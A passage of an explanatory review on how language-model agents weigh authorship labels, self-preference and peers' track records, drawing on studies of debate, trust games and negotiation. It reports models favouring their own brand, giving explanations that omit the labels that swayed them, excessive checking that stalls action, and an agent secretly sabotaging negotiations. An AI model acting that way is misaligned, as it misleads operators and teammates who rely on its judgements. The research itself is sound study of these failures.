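If agents differ in skill, knowing who gave which answer can be valuable. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and another is right 60% of the time, and they make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the stronger agent is right 86% of the time, so a judge told which agent is stronger should side with it. If the arguments are anonymous and the judge can't tell which is better, it will be right only half the time.

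Choi and colleagues came close to testing this. They told copies of Qwen-7B to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician, a programmer or a general assistant, and gave them the medical questions. When the agents disagreed, the others switched to the doctor's answer 52% of the time and to the assistant's 64% of the time. Without labels, both figures fell by a third.

But the doctor and the assistant were each right about 80% of the time on their own, so the doctor had no advantage in expertise that could be lost. The standard debate prompt also distinguishes only between an agent's own answer and another agent's, so the other agents may not have known which answer was the doctor's. Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be useful when it reflects real expertise, and they leave larger differences in skill to future work.

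### Human and AI labels

Other researchers have changed only a text's stated author. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 150 health questions, each with one answer from a human professional and one from GPT-4o. They labelled each answer "human-authored" for some readers and "AI-generated" for others. Forty people without medical training each rated 12 answers for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, and nobody saw the same answer under both labels. Eight language models did the same task.

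People gave answers an average trust rating of 3.80 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. The real source had a larger effect in the opposite direction, with GPT-4o's answers scoring 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62. All eight models also gave higher trust ratings under the human label, and most of these differences were statistically significant.

Sun and colleagues also measured attention inside six open models. Relative to its length, the label received more attention than the answer, especially when it was the human label. This doesn't establish that attention causes trust. A meaningless label, "[TAG]", received the most attention, and Sun and colleagues don't interpret that as a sign of greater trust.

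In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) got a different result for models. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a fallacy. One commenter, for example, argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to tradition. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. In reality, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

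| Label | People's average rating of fallacious comments (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

The labels made little difference to people's ratings of sound comments. Human labels seem to have made people less careful, since participants who saw them finished about three minutes sooner than the rest. Ratings with an AI label, by contrast, were close to those with no label.

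Three language models rated the same comments under the same labels, and their ratings hardly changed with the label. The ratings varied far more between models. For example, GPT-5.2 gave fallacious comments an average rating of 2.68, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 2.19.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results. The task probably matters, because a careful reader can find a fallacy in the comment itself, while the reliability of a health answer depends on medical facts that the answer may not prove. The studies also asked different questions, and an author's identity has more bearing on whether to trust an answer than on whether an argument is logical. If Nahar and colleagues had asked the models how much they trusted the commenters, the models might have shown a label effect on the same comments.

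The results may also differ less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues compared ratings of the same answer under two labels, which can reveal a small but consistent shift. Nahar and colleagues found some overall effect of labels on the models, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no reliable difference between any two labels in the models' ratings of logic.

### Questions of taste

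Label effects on models seem to be largest where there is no right answer. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of the two versions better matched a style such as "Cockney" or "science fiction".

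| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. The original labels named Queneau, whose fame could have influenced the result, but the models showed a similar bias when the labels were "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". They still favoured the human label when the alternative was "an award-winning AI". In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by each of the 14, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points.

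*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges of 100 pairs of short stories and 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions. Swapping the "human" and "language model" labels moved their choices by 16 and 22 percentage points on the stories, but only 4 and 6 points on the answers. The smaller effects are uncertain because, with 100 pairs, a shift of four points is four changed choices.

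More impressive labels had larger effects. On the everyday questions, swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown source" moved GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. Its choices moved by 30 points when Marioriyad and colleagues swapped labels that dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950.

The debate experiments loosely fit the same pattern. Choi and colleagues measured an average identity bias of about 0.07 on school mathematics, where an agent can redo the sums, and 0.30 on the medical questions. But the pattern is only suggestive, because these studies used different models and measures, and some of the models are now old.

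In Marioriyad and colleagues' tests, the models' explanations gave reasons such as clarity or completeness but never mentioned the labels. An operator who reads an agent's explanations could therefore miss a label effect.

### Self-preference

A model might also favour work because it comes from the same model or company. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two model names beside each word. When tested through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87–98% of these pairings.

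The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. The website's hidden instructions apparently tell the model that it is ChatGPT, but the interface doesn't. When the researchers added that information, GPT-4o favoured its own name in 91–94% of pairings. When they told it that it was Gemini or Claude, the figure fell below 1%. Models even favoured "Kingo", a model that doesn't exist, when told they were Kingo.

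The preference also affected practical advice. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale.

| What GPT-4o was told it was | Rating if the chatbot used GPT | Rating if the chatbot used Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also rated job candidates and security software. In 20 of 24 tests across the three tasks, they rated the option connected with their assigned identity significantly higher. Telling them to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the difference.

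Most of the differences were a fraction of a point, and the models rated descriptions of people and products rather than another agent's work. But operators routinely tell agents which model they are. If an operator tells the purchasing agent that it is Claude, the agent might judge a credit report marked "prepared with Claude" slightly less critically, and a sender could add that label even if it were false.

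Removing names would not remove a preference for a way of writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five language models chose between unlabelled texts by people and by models. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models had no detectable extra preference for their own texts, with a best estimate of about 2 percentage points and an upper bound of about 4. The paper discloses a competing interest, as its author runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

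Models can therefore favour AI-written text when they aren't told its source, but mark it down when they are told. In Sun and colleagues' study, the models rated GPT-4o's answers higher than the professionals', but rated any answer lower if it had an AI label.

### When to hide the source

Hiding the source from a judge makes sense when the label doesn't indicate how reliable the source is on the task, or when the judge can test the work well enough that knowing the source adds little. Debates between copies of one model meet the first condition, and a proof with a reliable checker meets the second. A bare "human" or "AI" label usually meets the first condition too, unless someone has measured which does better on that kind of work.

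When the judge can't test the work, as with the supplier's deliveries to other customers, it still needs the sender's record. It doesn't necessarily need the sender's name, since "17 of 18 earlier reports were correct" contains the relevant evidence without the firm's fame or the model's brand. (The next section discusses how well models use such records. In Chu and Huang's tests, the best of seven models used evidence about its partners almost perfectly.)

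The manufacturer can also hide a name from the judge without discarding it. An ordinary program could verify the sender's signature and permissions, look up its record, and decide how thoroughly to check the report. A language model could then assess the report with the names and labels removed, and the program could combine that verdict with the record using Bayes' rule. If the language model saw the name, the sender's reputation might count twice, once in the verdict and again in the calculation. The program would keep the names of the firm and its model in case the manufacturer needed to seek compensation or spot reports from copies of one model.

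Removing names from a report may not be enough, because its style or contents can reveal who wrote it. The manufacturer could at least test whether the labels matter by giving its agent a sample of old reports twice, swapping the labels the second time, and counting how many verdicts change. It should also run some reports twice with the same labels, because a language model sometimes changes its answer even when the input is the same. If swapping labels changes no more verdicts than repetition does, there is little reason to hide them.

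## How well agents in teams learn whom to rely on

A record such as "17 of 18 earlier reports were correct" helps the purchasing agent only if the agent uses the record to decide how much to check and notices when a source changes. Four experiments from 2026 tested language models on parts of this task. They used exam questions, arithmetic puzzles, written scenarios and mock negotiations, so their results are only a rough guide to how agents behave at work.

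### The flipped-identity test

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model takes other agents' track records into account. The model had to answer a question after seeing how its *peers*, the other agents in its team, had answered it and five earlier questions. The earlier answers were not marked as right or wrong, so the model had to judge them itself.

The first tests used two peers, one always right and one always wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, on maths and programming problems in the usual way, by rewarding correct final answers. When the peers showed their reasoning, the trained models got 84–87% of the problems right.

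The models mostly ignored their peers' track records. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the models had learned from the history which peer to believe or were picking whichever new answer looked better. They swapped the peers' identities on the new question, so that the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the peer that had always been wrong gave the right one. A model that simply followed the record would have got every question wrong, but accuracy fell by at most 5.4 percentage points, and in two of the four cases it rose slightly. When the peers gave only their answers, without reasoning, accuracy fell by 8–11 points in three cases and rose by 8 in the fourth.

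That isn't always a mistake, because by Yudkowsky's argument a model that can tell good reasoning from bad has little need for the speaker's history. But these models weren't testing the reasoning reliably either. Qwen got 65% of the maths problems right after training to work alone. With two wrong peers, it got 49% when they showed their reasoning and only 5% when they gave just their answers. It seems to have learned to choose between its peers' answers rather than to check them.

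### Judging the peers before seeing their answers

Zhou and colleagues' remedy splits the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the peers' past answers and writes a summary of how reliable each peer has been.
2. The model sees the new question, the peers' new answers and its own summary, but not the original history.

The model writes the summary before it sees the new answers, so it can't base its opinion of a peer on how convincing the latest answer sounds. When Zhou and colleagues instead kept everything in one stage and added a reward for naming the reliable peer, Qwen's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 73% to 62%. It had taken the shortcut of guessing the reliable peer from the new answers.

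They then tested larger models with four peers, one of which was always right while the other three argued persuasively for wrong answers. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge exam, when the models saw the peers' answers but not their arguments.

| Model | Alone | With peers but no history | Two stages | Two stages, identities flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
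| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

With the two-stage method, Gemini 3 Flash resisted the deceptive peers almost completely. But when the peer it trusted gave a wrong answer, it lost 50 points and did far worse than it would have done alone. Its losses ranged from 30 to 63 points across the two exams and the versions of the method. The drop is evidence that the model uses the record, as Zhou and colleagues say, but it also shows how much damage a trusted source can do. GPT-5-mini gained little from the record and lost little when the record was misleading, probably because the model relied more on its own judgement.

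The two-stage method's value depends on how often trusted sources suddenly fail. On these figures, Gemini 3 Flash would do better with it than without any history if such failures affected fewer than about one question in four. An attacker like Jia Tan, however, would choose deliberately which question to get wrong.

The tests also favoured heavy reliance, because Zhou and colleagues guaranteed that one peer would be reliable. Under the beta formula, a peer with five right answers out of five scores 0.86, so its next answer has a one-in-seven chance of being wrong. In these tests, a model lost nothing by treating 0.86 as certainty until the identities were flipped.

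One partial safeguard is to have the model first solve the question by itself, then include its reasoning in the second stage. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 35% to 55% when all four peers were wrong, still below the 72.5% it scored when it saw the wrong answers with no history.

A model that builds its own record of its peers' reliability must also be able to judge whether their past work was correct. Qwen 3-8B identified the reliable peer 87% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 40% of the time on GPQA, where guessing would have given 25%. The purchasing agent would have a similar problem if it built the credit-data firm's record from reports it couldn't check, so it would do better to wait and record whether the bearings arrived.

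The test sets contained only 90 MMLU-Pro questions and 40 GPQA questions, so each GPQA question is worth 2.5 points. The 50-point loss is too large to be sampling error, but many of the smaller differences between models and methods could be.

### Paying to check a teammate

Economists often measure trust by what people are willing to risk, since talk is cheap. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, applied the idea to language models in a survival game. Four agents play a series of games together. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes if someone gives a password that combines all four answers. For the other puzzles, an agent can see who endorses an answer but not the answer itself. In each round it has three options:

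- **Pass:** do nothing.
- **Check:** pay one coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. Each agent starts with four coins.
- **Volunteer:** submit a password, using teammates' hidden answers where necessary. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins as their score. Skipping a check therefore saves a coin, but a volunteer who relies on a wrong answer dies.

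Three of the agents ran on the model being tested. The fourth, called D, followed a script so Chen could decide when it made mistakes. The other agents weren't told about these mistakes and had to infer them when two agents endorsed different answers to D's puzzle or when a volunteer died.

Some models check a lot regardless of what their teammates have done, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. If a model with memory checked less than its memoryless version, Chen counted the difference as trust. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

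| Model | No memory | With memory and a reliable D | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | −76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | −73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | −58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | −8% |

Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini's fell by a smaller amount, and Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether that drop was statistically significant.

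This shows that past experience changed what the agents were willing to pay for, but not that they had formed an opinion of D in particular. The counts include checks on every teammate, and the whole team usually did well when D was reliable. One Opus agent justified its choice by citing a "perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in earlier games, which is a judgement about the team.

### Suspicion after a mistake

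D's mistakes show more clearly whom the agents blamed. When D got the first game wrong and the next ten right, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D's puzzle, compared with 7% in the memoryless version. Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, compared with 3%. The two Claude models kept about a quarter of their checks on D, so they watched the whole team instead of singling D out.

Even the focused checks may not have been a response to D's identity. D always held the fourth puzzle, so an agent that concluded "puzzle four is unreliable" would have behaved exactly like one that concluded "D is unreliable". Moving D to a different puzzle after its mistake would distinguish the two explanations.

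The timing of mistakes also affected how often the models checked D. Chen compared two mistakes in a row, in games 1 and 2, with two scattered mistakes, in games 1 and 5. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after the consecutive mistakes and 24% after the scattered ones. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases.

Counting mistakes would not produce this pattern. After eleven games, the plain beta formula gives D the same score whether the two mistakes were consecutive or scattered. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, D scores slightly lower when the mistakes are scattered (0.79 rather than 0.80), because one of them is more recent. Chen suggests that the agents carried a short account of D from game to game, and that two mistakes in a row were more likely to turn that account into "D is unreliable".

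A bad first impression may matter as much as a cluster of mistakes. When D made two consecutive mistakes in games 4 and 5, after three good games, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, less than after the scattered mistakes. Chen ran only ten series of games for each pattern of mistakes, and five with a reliable D, so fine comparisons like this one are uncertain.

A short run of errors, such as one caused by a faulty software update, could leave agents in a team suspicious of a source long after someone has fixed the fault. Agents that respond to a single mistake as the Claude models did could also spend the operator's money checking sources that never erred.

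### Deaths from indecision

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and did worst under every pattern of mistakes. In the games where D sometimes failed, 44% of its agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. Chen found that 99% of Flash's deaths came from rounds when nobody volunteered.

| Model | Checks per game | Died because nobody volunteered | Died after a wrong password |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.9 | about 11% | about 5% |
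| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | about 56% | under 1% |

(The percentages of agents that died follow from Chen's figures for survival and causes of death.) Flash did avoid wrong passwords, but this led to many more deaths from delay.

Chen concludes that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is right wherever delay is dangerous, as it is in the game, which kills an agent whenever nobody acts. But a purchasing agent that can wait a day for an order of bearings faces no such penalty. Flash may also have been hesitant because it was a weaker model, which would explain both its checking and its stalling, so the comparison doesn't prove that checking caused the indecision.

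None of the other models had a policy that suited every condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable, earning 3.79 coins per agent against 3.80, but it earned only 1.92 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet earned less with a reliable D, at 3.08, but still earned 2.71 after the same two failures.

### Scenarios with a known best choice

Chen's game can show that one model checks more than another, but not how many checks are ideal. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best choice. In each, they tell the model how its partners behave and what every option costs, then have it make three decisions in a row. They find the option with the lowest expected total cost at each step by working backwards through every possible outcome.

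In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs, of types X, Y and X. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30% of the time. The model can delegate a job for free or pay for a backup that always works but reveals nothing about the partner. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's skill at X, with good and weak then equally likely.

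For the last job, a failure costs 12 and the backup costs 3.5. The right choice depends on how the first job went:

| Result of the first X job | Chance the partner was good at X | After the software change | Chance of success on the last job | Expected loss from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 87.5% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 3.18 |
| Failure | 25% | 35% | 51% | 5.88 |

The model should delegate after a success and buy the backup after a failure, regardless of the result of the Y job. The purchasing agent must make a similar calculation when the credit-data firm changes its model.

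GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios. The lowest of the seven models managed 56.5%.

| Model | All three decisions right | Unneeded checks (out of 32 cases) | Paid a little more to learn (out of 15 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
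| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

The middle column covers cases in which the model could test a partner before work began, but the best choice was not to. Six of the seven models bought unneeded tests. Chu and Huang call all six persistent, but the word fits Sonnet, which bought 29, better than DeepSeek, which bought 5. In one case, every model except Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and would have saved only 0.046 on average later. Of the 108 unneeded tests, 61 had no expected benefit even before subtracting the fee, usually because the result couldn't improve a later decision, as when a manufacturer checks a report on the only supplier it can use.

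Some models also skipped tests when buying one was the best choice. Haiku did so in 8 of 42 such cases, and Qwen in 5. So telling an agent to check more, or to check less, would fix some errors and add others.

### Learning about partners by working with them

The last column of that table is about a cheaper way to gather evidence. In one case, a model can reserve routes from two advisers or use one adviser's route. Reserving both costs slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860 on average), but it reveals only whether at least one route worked. Using a single adviser's route shows whether that adviser was right, which helps with later decisions. Over all three steps, the single route costs 8.68 on average and the double reservation 9.28.

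Sonnet chose the option from which it would learn less in 14 of 15 such cases. Seven of the tasks also had a version in which the model could buy an explicit audit. Sonnet made the best first choice in all seven of those versions, but in none of the seven where the evidence would have come from ordinary work. It seems to recognise a chance to learn when the option is called an audit.

Models also stop exploring too soon. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had agents choose between two peers, one better than the other, for 50 rounds. In 30 runs of each agent, the models usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one, and stayed with it. A standard algorithm that retries neglected options found the better peer much more reliably. An agent that behaved like these models might never discover that a newcomer had become better than its usual supplier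 of credit reports, so an ordinary program might be better at deciding when to try a new supplier.

Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model, so they can't say how much a model's choices vary between runs. An unreadable answer ended the scenario and counted as an error, which lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Qwen in particular. The scenarios are also simpler than real work because the rules give the model a partner's exact success rate, whereas someone who buys credit reports has to estimate it.

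Even giving a model the correct probabilities may do little to improve its decisions. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence so far. When they compared decisions made after the same events, Luna corrected four errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six but made five new ones.

### Spotting an adversary and still failing to agree

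Sarker and colleagues found the same weakness in repeated negotiations. In their framework, TASMAN, five agents negotiate a project with five issues, such as budget and location, and four options for each. A deal needs four of the five votes within 15 rounds. One agent secretly tries to make every negotiation fail while passing as an ordinary tough negotiator. Every negotiation has at least seven deals that all four honest agents could accept, so they could always succeed without the adversary's vote.

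Sarker and colleagues had the same agents play 20 games, and after each game every agent gave each of the others a trust score. They compared three scoring methods, in which the agent counted good and bad behaviour for the beta formula, filled in a fixed scorecard, or chose its own criteria. The negotiating agents carried only these scores into the next game.

The agents identified the adversary quickly. In teams with two hard bargainers among the honest agents, 82.5–100% of the honest agents' assessments gave the adversary the lowest score by the fifth game. No scoring method was best for both models Sarker and colleagues focused on. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with its own criteria (98%, averaged over all 20 games), while Grok 4.1 Fast did worst with its own (75–89%). The beta formula was the only method that stayed above 89% for both.

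But without advice on how to use the scores, neither model reached significantly more agreements than it did with no scores. The table shows the results for Grok and the beta formula in teams with one hard bargainer.

| What the honest agents had | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Scores but no advice | 35.5% |
| The scores from the row above, plus advice | 66.0% |
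| Scores and advice from the start | 68.5% |
| Advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 55.5% |

The third row is the most informative. Sarker and colleagues gave new agents the scores that earlier agents had formed without advice, and told them how to use those scores. Agreement rose by about 30 points, although the scores were no more accurate than before. Neither result in the last two rows differed significantly from having no scores, which helps to rule out the advice alone as the cause.

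In many failed games, one hard bargainer and the adversary rejected a proposal that every honest agent could have accepted. In teams with two hard bargainers, this happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores. The agents' private reasoning shows that the hard bargainers had usually identified the adversary but rarely realised that it would vote no regardless, which made their own votes decisive. Gemini also ignored or set aside its trust scores in most of these votes, which may be why it gained less than Grok even though its scores were often more accurate.

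Each agent could also calculate exactly what a deal was worth to it, so a proposer's reputation could help it judge only whether a better offer was likely to follow, not the value of the current one. Even so, among offers that were better than no deal, agents accepted 46–58% from proposers they trusted and 19–42% from those they didn't. Some of those rejections may have been sensible tactics, but in other cases agents turned down a good offer because of who made it.

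The main results cover only two models because the others left little to measure. Some reached a deal in more than 94% of games even without trust scores, while others often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal. Sarker and colleagues ran ten series of 20 games for each condition, always with a single adversary. They did not test adversaries that adapt to other agents' suspicions, which they leave for future work.

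*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, in which agents' peers differed mainly in what evidence they could see. Memories of earlier consultations changed whom the agents asked for help, but the study detected no improvement in the accuracy of their answers.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments directly compares relying on a source's name with relying on an output check of known accuracy. Zhou and colleagues measured whether a record changes which answer a model accepts, but the only check on a new answer was the model's own reasoning. Chen measured how much an agent will give up to check its teammates, but the checks were easy arithmetic. Chu and Huang measured how close decisions come to the lowest possible cost. Their scenarios specify how reliable partners are and what tests reveal, but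 the partners are roles in a story, such as a "junior" source, rather than firms or models with reputations. Sarker and colleagues measured whether agents could recognise bad faith and whether this led to more agreements, but their agents had no finished work to inspect.

A direct test could use the purchasing agent's reports. Half would come from a source with 17 good results out of 18, and half from a newcomer. Each report would pass either a weak check that lets through 50% of bad reports or a strict one that lets through 1%. Knowing which check the report had passed, the agent would estimate how likely it was to be good. If both checks pass 95% of good reports, the correct estimates after the weak check are 94% for the established source and 66% for the newcomer. After the strict check, they are 99.9% and 99.0%.

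An agent would be giving identity too much weight if it still strongly preferred the established source after the strict check, and too little if it treated the two sources alike after the weak check. The researchers could also attach a famous company's name to a random half of the reports, without changing the records. Any difference the name made would be an effect of the label, not of sensible use of the record.
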